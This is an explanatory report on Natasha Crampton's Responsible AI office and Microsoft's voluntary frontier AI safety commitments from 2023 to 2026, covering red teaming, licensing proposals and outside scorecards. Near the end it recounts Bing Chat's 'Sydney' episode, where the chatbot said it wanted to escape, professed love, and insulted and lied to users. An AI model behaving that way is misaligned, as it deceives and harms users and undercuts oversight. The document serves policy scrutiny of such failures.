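# Natasha Crampton and Microsoft's voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

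## Natasha Crampton's role at Microsoft and her view of AI governance

Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer and heads its Office of Responsible AI. Between July 2023 and May 2024, Microsoft made three sets of voluntary public commitments about how it would test, secure and release its most capable AI. No law required these commitments, and no regulator enforces them as such. Crampton's office is responsible for turning such commitments into rules for Microsoft's engineers, and she has spoken publicly in support of the commitments.

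The promises mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Microsoft's 2023 papers also use the phrase "highly capable models". A promise about frontier models covers different systems each year. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is nowhere near the frontier today.

### Career and office

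Crampton, a lawyer from Auckland, New Zealand, was living in Seattle when RNZ interviewed her for *Calling home Natasha Crampton in Seattle USA*. According to a speaker biography from the UN Global Compact, she worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, then spent seven years in Microsoft's subsidiaries there, helping customers in heavily regulated industries move to the cloud. She then became lead counsel to the Aether Committee, Microsoft's advisory committee on responsible AI. She has also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which worked on recommendations for international governance. She served in a personal capacity, so its recommendations are not Microsoft policy.

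In *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, a 2023 Microsoft interview, Crampton said that researchers set up Aether in 2017, Microsoft adopted a set of AI principles in 2018, and the Office of Responsible AI followed in 2019. She said much of the office's early work was finding out what a principle such as accountability means in practice for an engineering team.

Crampton describes how the office fits into the company most fully in a May 2023 blog post, Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). The office builds and coordinates the governance structure. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, co-chair the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the office. Crampton reports to Smith. Accountability for carrying out the rules rests with the senior business leaders on the Council, and each core business group has its own leaders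 and a network of "champions" to help do this. By 2026 the Council was meeting quarterly, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), and the company's responsible AI leaders also regularly briefed a board committee.

So Crampton's office does not build the products, and it is not the top of the chain. Its most direct influence over particular products comes through what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses reviews. A team must bring its project to the office if foreseeable use or misuse could have any of these effects:

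- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets health care first;
- significant physical or psychological injury;
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras that could deter people from assembling in public.

Microsoft counts more than 1,900 such submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. These counts do not show how often a review changed or stopped a product. Microsoft describes the office's role as oversight and guidance. A joint Microsoft-OpenAI body, the Deployment Safety Board, also reviews frontier models before release.

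Crampton chose this spread-out design because, she wrote in Microsoft's May 2023 post, a single team or discipline in charge of ethical AI would not have met the company's aims. She said she had borrowed the model from the way Microsoft runs privacy, security and accessibility. Nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI at the time, 129 of them full time. She also responded to criticism of the closure of Microsoft's Ethics & Society team. The company had moved some of its members into product design groups and then wound down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Crampton called this a hard decision and defended the resulting structure as better. She may be right that specialists get more done when they work beside engineers, but specialists inside a product group also answer to people who want to ship the product, which the post does not address.

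### The Responsible AI Standard

The office's main tool is the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for building and releasing AI systems. The first version dates from 2019. Microsoft published the second in June 2022, which was unusual for an internal standard, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. Over the year to mid-2026, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the entire standard.

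The new version sorts AI technology into models, platform services and applications. The models include MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft trained. Foundry Agent Service, which developers use to build software agents, is a platform service, and Microsoft 365 Copilot is an application. Each group has core requirements that always apply, and scenario requirements are added in particular cases, such as when the model is a frontier model or the system can act on its own. The Standard also has a new chapter for technology that Microsoft deploys from others, separate from the chapter for technology it develops itself.

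An employee who wants to release a generative AI feature answers a few factual questions about it, and an internal tool then assigns the matching requirements. The team must identify, measure and reduce the risks before a pre-release review. By Microsoft's count, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

The scenario requirements matter most for the voluntary commitments because they turn promises about frontier models into instructions for particular teams. Microsoft designed this part to be easy to change, which helps when the technology moves quickly but also lets the company rewrite the rule behind a promise without asking anyone outside.

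### A signatory that sold another company's models

Most developers that sign safety promises about frontier models train those models themselves. In 2023, however, the frontier models Microsoft sold came from OpenAI, and it had trained few large models of its own. Customers rented GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and OpenAI's technology also ran the new Bing search engine.

A safety commitment means something different for a company that hosts and sells a model than for the one that develops it. The developer decides what data to train the model on and how much computing to use. Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. For the largest models, the total has 25 or more zeros, and laws use such totals to define which models they cover. Microsoft did not make these training decisions for GPT-4. As the company that hosted and sold the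 model, it could decide who got access, which filters to apply, and how closely to watch for misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights on its servers, because anyone who copies these learned numbers has the model.

Microsoft could also do red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. In Microsoft's 2023 interview, Crampton said that when the company received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, it immediately assembled a group to test the raw model. Microsoft used the findings to plan safeguards for Bing and passed them to OpenAI, which could try to build more safety into the model itself. One of the testers' main worries was hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. By November Microsoft had worked out how to measure it, and the company's main remedy was to tie Bing's answers to search results. The episode shows fairly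 well that a deployer can test early and add safeguards around a model, but must rely on someone else to change the model itself.

Microsoft and OpenAI's relationship has since loosened. After a restructuring in October 2025, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models was still exclusive. That exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Under the terms Microsoft published, its non-exclusive licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI may serve its products through any cloud provider, though they normally appear first on Azure. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft remains a major shareholder, having invested more than $13 billion, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). The change matters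 for safety commitments because if Microsoft held back an OpenAI model over some risk, customers might now get the same model from a competitor.

Microsoft has meanwhile become a developer of large models itself. It has put Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, into parts of Copilot, as Malik reported. It has also trained more models of its own, a shift that *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described in June. Promises about training and about a developer's own tests therefore apply to Microsoft far more directly now than in 2023, when they had little to apply to.

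Microsoft still earns much of its AI revenue through OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, put the share at about 70% in August 2026. Microsoft's deals with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its total revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). When Microsoft reviews an OpenAI model for safety, it is therefore reviewing the product of a company that provides a good part of its income.

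### Crampton's general position

Crampton writes about AI governance mostly as a problem of organisation. In the May 2023 post she named three essentials: committed leaders, a governance structure that brings engineers, researchers and policy staff together under usable guidelines, and investment in people. These describe how a company should work rather than what level of risk it should refuse to accept. In the interview from the same year she called responsible AI "a forever job" and said her field knows many of the research questions to ask but does not yet have the answers.

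Fixed rules will age badly if the answers are missing, which leads to her preference for rules that can adapt. She returned to adaptability in her signed foreword to the 2026 transparency report, presenting the rebuilt Standard as a way to respond faster as capabilities grow. She also wrote that Microsoft has to earn and keep trust through disciplined governance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the unsigned company post that introduced the report in September, makes a similar argument. Its central claim is that "model capability alone will not determine the impact of AI", which also depends on how well organisations govern what they build and deploy. The post also argues for shared standards, because nobody can judge progress if every company measures risk in its own way. That is a fair point, but it is also a problem for voluntary commitments, since each signatory largely decides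 for itself how to measure whether it has kept them.

Crampton does not think companies should be left to govern themselves. *Global governance* (Smith and Crampton, 2024) introduces a book of case studies on international institutions, first published in May 2024 and updated that September. Smith and Crampton describe three connected layers of AI governance: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. They say the international layer should manage globally significant risks, make national rules compatible and spread the benefits of AI widely. To do this, they want institutions that monitor global risks, set standards, build scientific consensus and widen access to resources such as computing.

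Civil aviation is the most instructive of their cases. Governments and industry experts write standards together at the International Civil Aviation Organization, individual countries enforce them, and audits check that they do. A voluntary commitment provides jointly written standards without national enforcement. Smith and Crampton do not propose particular legal duties for AI developers in the essay. The September update added a caution from experts they had consulted, who wanted policy to rest on stronger science and saw areas where policymaking had already moved ahead of it.

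By July 2026 her public remarks had turned towards national control of AI. Her main point is in the headline of an interview she gave in Geneva, Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI*, summarises her other points, which are that countries should use the best global technology while keeping control over how they deploy and govern it, and that poorer countries must not fall further behind. Allen also calls this a clever position for Microsoft, which sells that technology to governments. Much of what Crampton argues for, such as compatible national rules and customers' trust, would likewise serve the public while helping Microsoft sell cloud services.

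Crampton has said little about the largest risks. In an undated interview with GZERO Media, introduced with the old story of an AI that runs amok, she said her team concentrates on keeping humans involved in decisions and ready to step in if a system starts to behave in unintended ways. The published summary paraphrases her and doesn't explain how people would step in or who would have the authority. The setting was also friendly, since the interview is part of Global Stage, a series GZERO Media (2026) produces in partnership with Microsoft.

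Crampton appears to have made no public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction or whether developers should pause. Her remark about stepping in and the essay's mention of "globally significant" risks seem to be the closest she has come. Other parts of Microsoft have since addressed human control at more length. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reported that the company released a draft code of conduct stressing human oversight in September 2026, amid calls from within the industry to slow AI development. The *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* comes from Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, so it would be a mistake to read it as Crampton's view.

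### The three sets of promises

- **July 2023:** the White House voluntary commitments, to which Microsoft added pledges of its own.
- **October 2023:** the safety policies that Microsoft published for the UK AI Safety Summit, which opened on 1 November. Crampton's post about them appeared on Microsoft's blog on 27 October.
- **May 2024:** the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and other companies made at the Seoul summit. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 to meet them, and revised it in February 2026.

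## The July 2023 White House commitments and the pledges Microsoft added

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments about AI made by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft also published 14 pledges of its own. Some repeat the shared commitments in more detail, and others go well beyond them.

### The eight shared commitments

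The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models or systems, with particular attention to these areas: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a system can do with tools or control of physical equipment; whether a model can copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. They also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

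To guard against theft and find undiscovered security flaws, the companies committed to limiting access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

Four of the commitments fall under the category of trust. The companies would help users tell whether audio or images were AI-generated, publish reports on significant new models, prioritise research on societal risks, and use frontier AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The reports would include safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

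Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4 as an example of a model already at that frontier, so these commitments didn't cover the main model Microsoft was selling at the time. The text includes no test, such as an amount of training computation, for deciding when one model is more powerful than another. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model each company had itself produced. Under that wording, a Microsoft model could be covered without being more powerful than GPT-4.

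The commitments have no end date. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but did not say who would decide when that had happened.

### Microsoft's 14 pledges

Brad Smith wrote *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, the post that announced Microsoft's support for the White House commitments. He thanked Crampton, Kevin Scott and four other colleagues for their work on responsible AI. The pledges were therefore the company's rather than her personal programme, though her office had to turn many of them into rules.

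Microsoft (2023) set out the details in a 13-page paper dated 19 July, two days before the White House event. In his post, Smith named four of the company's additions: a national registry of high-risk AI systems, a pilot of a public research computing resource, wide use of a federal risk framework, and cybersecurity practices designed for AI. He did not discuss licensing, the most far-reaching addition, in the text of the post. In the policies it prepared for the UK summit that October, Microsoft (2023) used blue labels to mark its independent commitments. The table below compares the wording of the July paper with the White House text. Shared and independent commitments are sometimes hard to separate, because several pledges restate a shared commitment and then extend it.

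| No. | Microsoft's pledge | Counterpart in the White House text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team AI systems, using independent testers for high-risk ones | Yes |
| 2 | Join a forum to develop standards for safety evaluations | Yes |
| 3 | Label AI-generated images and other media | Yes |
| 4 | Follow the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Only as an example of a shared standard |
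| 5 | Adopt safety plans, monitoring and "safety brakes" | No direct counterpart |
| 6 | Manage the cybersecurity risks of AI products | Partly: weight security and rewards for reporting flaws |
| 7 | Exchange information about threats to highly capable models | Yes |
| 8 | Support a licensing regime | No |
| 9 | Support "know-your-customer" rules for AI services | No |
| 10 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document its limits | Partly: reports on new models |
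| 11 | Give academic researchers more access to models | No direct counterpart |
| 12 | Explore joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource | No |
| 13 | Publish an annual transparency report | Partly: reports on new models |
| 14 | Support a national registry of high-risk AI systems | No |

Parts of the paper describe things Microsoft was already doing or had already announced. Microsoft begins the first pledge by promising to "continue to test" its systems, and it had announced its image-labelling plan at a developer conference in May. Keeping such promises is still useful, but it is weak evidence that the White House changed what Microsoft did.

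### Promises that someone could check

The word "independent" has two meanings in the pledge on red teaming. For a high-risk application, the testers must be independent of the team building the product, but they can still be Microsoft employees. The strictest rule covers highly capable models that Microsoft trains itself, which it had barely begun to build at the time. Their testers must include at least one independent expert from outside the company and must look for dangerous capabilities before release. The loosest rule covers OpenAI's models, which were the frontier models Microsoft was selling. For these, Microsoft promised only to refer its Azure customers to the test results that OpenAI made available. Microsoft promised to share summaries of its own results with "key stakeholders" as appropriate, but not to publish the results in full.

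Microsoft also said that before training any highly capable model, it would write a safety plan setting out precautions for the whole training process. This is one of the better pledges, because the company must decide on precautions before it has spent the money and has a finished model it wants to release. But Microsoft did not promise to publish the plans, and outsiders cannot check unpublished plans.

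The "safety brakes" apply to systems Microsoft builds that use highly capable models to control critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Such a system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if it behaves in unintended ways. However, a malfunctioning system may fail to detect its own malfunction. Microsoft's licensing proposal partly addressed this problem, as it would give the data centre operator a separate ability to intervene.

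The company promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, "where applicable", with stricter controls for highly capable models. Encryption protects against someone who steals the files without the key, but much less against an employee with legitimate access, so the paper pairs it with access controls and monitoring for unauthorised copying.

Two pledges included a date. Microsoft expected to finish by the end of 2023 a system that would automatically attach signed provenance data (a record of where an image came from) to images made with Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. Crampton reported in Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) that the Bing part was working by late October. Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to update the White House by the end of the year on recommended standards for safety evaluations. They wanted standards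 clear enough for third parties to evaluate independently. Because they owed the update to the White House and not to the public, the companies could have kept this promise without anyone outside government knowing.

The annual transparency report is the easiest to check. Microsoft has published three, in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### Licences, customer checks and a public registry

The licensing idea predates the White House commitments. Microsoft had put it forward in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, and the July paper refers readers to that document for more detail. The proposed regime would work roughly as follows:

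1. A new regulator sets a threshold that catches only the small number of models at or beyond the frontier. The threshold could rest on capability or on the amount of computing used.
2. A developer above the threshold notifies the regulator before starting a large training run.
3. The developer assesses the model for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and internal and external experts test it at several checkpoints before release. The level of risk determines how widely the developer may deploy it, and monitoring continues afterwards.
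4. The data centres that train and run such models need licences too. To get one, an operator must meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for compliance with export controls.
5. Companies carry out checks modelled on the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions.

Microsoft extended the last step to cover cloud, customers and content. The developer of a powerful model would have to know which cloud the model runs on. In sensitive cases, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. Labels would let the public recognise AI-generated content. Microsoft also suggested that data centres might report any computing use large enough to look like a major training run, which would help a regulator find developers who had not given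 notice.

Microsoft leaned towards a capability threshold, arguing that it would last longer than one based on computing. That is probably right, since developers keep learning to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. But the second step requires notice before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. A workable law would probably need a computing threshold for the notice and a capability threshold for the later steps.

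The idea was contentious from the start. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) raised the fear of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Microsoft, with its lawyers, could bear the cost of a licence more easily than a start-up could. But Microsoft said it did not want to regulate the wide range of existing models, and licensing data centres would have put its own cloud business under a regulator. Much would have depended on where the regulator set the threshold for requiring a licence.

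The registry, a simpler proposal, would be a website run by the federal government where the public could look up high-risk AI systems and read, in non-technical language, where and how each was used and what its operator had done to make it safe. Microsoft pointed to Amsterdam's Algorithm Register as a model and offered to help write the template.

Microsoft promised to "support the development of" licensing, customer checks and the registry. These promises are very different from a promise to encrypt weights, because Microsoft could keep them by publishing a proposal, even if Congress did nothing. The company could have started wider customer checks or a public list of its own high-risk systems without a law, but the pledges do not commit it to either. Microsoft also listed its support for licensing and the registry a second time, among its cybersecurity commitments, which slightly inflates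 the total.

Microsoft still backed licensing in October 2023, when it told the UK government that it supported a "globally coordinated" regime. Its position since then is harder to establish. In February 2026, Smith told a summit in India that AI companies already know how they should behave on matters such as protecting children and the effects of AI on jobs, whether or not governments have legislated (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). Those remarks were not about licensing, but their tone was very different from Microsoft's in 2023.

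In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity risk. Officials later pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that both restrictions had eased, and that Smith thought the government was right to act on the Fable concern but had only one tool available. He told Fortune (2026) that "the government doesn't have the tools it needs" and that it should be able to do what is necessary without being heavy-handed. By then, critics were comparing federal policy to a licensing regime without a statute or clear rules behind it.

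In 2026 Smith was still asking for more government power over AI, but in much vaguer terms than three years earlier. A licensing law could supply the missing tools, but so could something far lighter. It is unclear whether Microsoft still wants the regime it described in 2023 or the registry.

### Criticism in 2023 and the evidence since

The White House commitments were weakest on oversight and enforcement, and reporters noticed this on the first day. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. NPR's report, carried by the Ohio broadcaster WOUB, also found no exact outline of what the White House could do if a company fell short. The administration answered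 that it would use "every lever" the federal government had.

Nonnecke (2023) supported the commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, but conceded that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late". Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, gave the companies some credit for fairly detailed statements of intent. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the commitments "a valuable first step" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said they must lead to binding regulation. The White House had also said in the commitments document that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be necessary.

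It is reasonable to defend the commitments as a first step, but that defence only works if further steps follow. In the meantime, somebody has to check whether the companies are keeping their promises. The White House set up no mechanism for this, so Wang and colleagues tried to do it by scoring all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red teaming, for example, they asked whether a company tests internally, whether it uses external testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks on the White House list. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement rate is decent, but it shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation.

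Microsoft satisfied 22 of the 30 indicators, or 73.3%. It came fourth, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). Its score was well above the average of 53.3% but slightly below the 74.4% average for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft helped found.

Red teaming was Microsoft's worst area, with one point out of three. It got credit for internal testing but none for external testing or for covering all the listed risks. It also missed points on sharing information with government, having an insider-threat programme, publishing safety evaluations and discussing societal risks. It got full marks for rewarding outside reports of flaws and for labelling AI-generated media.

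On average, the companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because it lists Palantir at zero in the text and at 100% in the score table. Microsoft scored 67%, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its score was based on its statements that it had a secure environment for models and controlled access to them.

The study's main limit is that it measures disclosure. A company may score zero because it does nothing or because it does the work without disclosing it, which can be sensible for security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A point shows that a company has described a practice, not that the practice works. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour worked against them. They also scored each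 company on its flagship model, which does not suit Microsoft well because its most important models in this period came from OpenAI. They criticised the White House for giving companies with very different roles essentially the same commitments.

Microsoft would probably earn a point today on some of the items where Wang and colleagues gave it zero. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said it had worked over the previous year with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with government because they had similar agreements with the center's predecessor.

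Microsoft's yearly totals of more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews come from the same report. More than 30% of the sensitive-use cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

Readers can't tell from such totals how strict the reviews are, because a company could report 2,500 reviews whether it approved every project unchanged or rejected half of them. It is also slightly unclear what Microsoft counted, since it describes the 2,500 in one place as releases it assessed and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance. Figures for how many products the reviewers stopped, delayed or sent back for changes would be far more informative.

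The case studies, which Microsoft had promised in 2023 as part of the annual report, are better evidence on this point. In one, a team testing an image model for child-safety risks made its filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. That is a real trade-off, but Microsoft chose which cases to include. Wang and colleagues recommended a more systematic approach, in which companies regularly report what they have done about each commitment. They pointed to a web page where Anthropic matches its commitments to its actions. Microsoft organizes its account of how it develops AI by the functions of the NIST framework, so readers who want to check the 14 pledges have to match each one to the evidence themselves.

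## The safety policies Microsoft published for the 2023 UK summit

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, which the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains:

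- responsible capability scaling, meaning a plan for managing risk as models become more capable;
- model evaluations and red teaming;
- model reporting and information sharing, with governments as well as users;
- security controls, including those that protect model weights;
- a reporting structure for outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
- identifiers of AI-generated material;
- research on the risks AI poses;
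- preventing and monitoring misuse;
- data input controls and audits, which can find and remove training data likely to make a model more dangerous.

On the same day, the government published its own suggested practices for each area, which were voluntary. The practices on capability scaling were the most demanding. A developer would set out in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and how dangerous a model's abilities would have to become before it slowed or paused its work. But Donelan had asked the companies only to describe their policies, so Microsoft's answer is largely a progress report on its July promises.

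### Crampton's post of 27 October

Crampton summarised the progress in a short post on Microsoft's blog, which ties each step to one of the White House commitments.

| Step | July commitment |
|---|---|
| New members and internal guidance for the AI Red Team | Red teaming and evaluation |
| Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software, linked to the Responsible AI Standard | Security |
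| Provenance data in Bing Image Creator | Tools to identify AI-generated audio and images |
| Grants to 125 research projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries, and money for an AI Safety Fund | Research on societal risks |
| Launch of the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Information sharing and evaluation standards |

Of these steps, the security change may have mattered most inside the company. Every product team already had to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, so linking it to the Responsible AI Standard gave Microsoft another chance to catch teams that had skipped a responsible AI requirement.

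The research grants fit their commitment less well, because the programme also funds beneficial applications of AI and scientific discovery. Microsoft did not say how many of the 125 projects dealt with risks. Crampton did not say how many people had joined the AI Red Team, but she gave an example of its work. After OpenAI had red-teamed its image model DALL-E 3, Microsoft's team built on those results to test Bing Image Creator.

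All five steps fall under the commitments Microsoft shared with other companies. The post reports no progress on the licensing regime or the public registry that Microsoft had separately said it would support.

### How the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work

The post introduced a much longer paper in which Microsoft answered the UK's questions area by area. Its answer on capability scaling centres on the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. The process had these steps:

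1. Microsoft and OpenAI together define capability thresholds.
2. A model that meets a threshold needs a review before its first release or before it goes into a further product.
3. Teams at the two companies prepare detailed evidence for the board. It records how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties.
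4. The board reviews the model. Part of its job is to discover what the model can do.
5. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the product that contains the model.

The last step is useful because filters and limits on use can make a product safer than the bare model, and Microsoft can measure whether they work only once they are in place. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment called for them. By October 2023 they had put several frontier models, including GPT-4, through the review.

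The paper leaves out the thresholds, so an outsider could not tell which models needed a review or whether one had missed it. It also does not say who sat on the board, what happened if the two companies disagreed, or whether the board had ever refused a release. The thresholds triggered only a review, whereas the UK had suggested that developers name the point at which they would slow down or pause. Microsoft did not publish its own capability thresholds until February 2025.

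In the paper, Microsoft refers readers to OpenAI's response for how OpenAI developed its models, and says the two documents should be "read together". This is reasonable, since Microsoft did not train those models. But in that response, OpenAI described a Risk-Informed Development Policy that it had not finished writing.

Microsoft was also still "building out" the capacity to organise the outside expert tests on biosecurity and cybersecurity that it had promised in July for its own highly capable models. It had not yet released a model of this kind, so it had not broken the promise.

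The paper is more concrete on misuse. Azure OpenAI stored customers' prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days so that Microsoft could look for patterns of abuse. Customers could apply to have this monitoring switched off if they met certain conditions and attested that they would keep to specific uses. Companies with confidential data presumably wanted that option, but without monitoring, Microsoft had to rely on their word about how they used the service.

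The UK wanted to know how companies keep dangerous material out of training data, but Microsoft's answer on data inputs mostly doesn't address this. Microsoft wrote instead about the quality and representativeness of data sets, the privacy of customers' data, and its offer to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants.

### How outside researchers scored the documents

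Soon after the companies published their policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, released a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers compared the six companies' documents with the 42 practices in the government's paper. They gave two points if a document clearly met a practice, one if it might have, and none if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

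Anthropic came first with 82%. Microsoft and Google DeepMind tied on 75%, just ahead of OpenAI on 74%, while Amazon scored 58% and Meta 48%. The gap between Microsoft and OpenAI is about one point out of 84, which is too small to be meaningful in such a quick exercise. Microsoft earned a C on the reviewers' grading scale.

The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent, though they wanted more protection for model weights, such as requiring several people to authorise access. Microsoft lost most of its points on capability scaling, because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. OpenAI lost points in the same area for not having published that policy. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy at the time.

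Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also found that none of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data or showed that it was ready for worst-case misuse, including that it could quickly roll back or withdraw a model.

These scores are based on what the companies had written by late October 2023, not on whether they did it. The later scoring of the White House commitments was also based on what companies had written. Bing provides some evidence of whether Microsoft did what it wrote.

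### Bing Chat as Microsoft's worked example

Microsoft used Bing Chat, its GPT-4-based search chatbot, as an example of how it handles risk. The paper uses the NIST framework's terms, in which a company maps risks by finding them, measures how common they are, and manages them by putting safeguards in place.

To map the risks, Microsoft red-teamed the underlying model with OpenAI. A mixed group of experts then ran many rounds of tests on the chatbot itself before the limited preview. Some attacked it, while others used it as an ordinary person would and looked for problems. Testing continued after release, with people from different regions and backgrounds trying to break the system.

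Microsoft then developed ways to measure jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), harmful content, and claims that the chatbot's sources did not support. It partly automated these measurements so it could repeat them whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

The safeguards included a gradual release, links to source websites, filters on harmful output, and standing instructions on how the model should behave. Microsoft also capped the number of exchanges in each session "to limit conversational drift".

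The October paper does not explain how that cap came about, so a reader could easily take it for a precaution that Microsoft had planned. In February 2023, soon after the preview began, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him, according to Fortune (2023). Business Today (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted and lied to other users, and even claimed to identify its enemies. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns.

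The paper doesn't say whether testing before launch missed this behaviour, or whether Microsoft found it but did not shorten conversations in response. Microsoft's main remedy for made-up facts, tying answers to search results, would do little to stop a chatbot from becoming hostile in a long conversation.

In Microsoft's defence, companies release products gradually because no one finds every failure in advance. The preview reached a limited group, and Microsoft acted quickly once the problem became obvious. After Microsoft had worked on it for several months, users could again hold longer conversations without such outbursts.

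Warnings before February weaken that defence, since a gradual release protects people only if the company notices what early users report. Windows Central found that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot publicly in India in November 2022, and that users there ran into similar trouble and complained about it. OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Today, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

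### The test in India

When those complaints surfaced, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". This may be accurate about how the tests began, but it did not mention that they later included GPT-4 before its release.

That allegation reached the press in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might be keeping employees from saying more.

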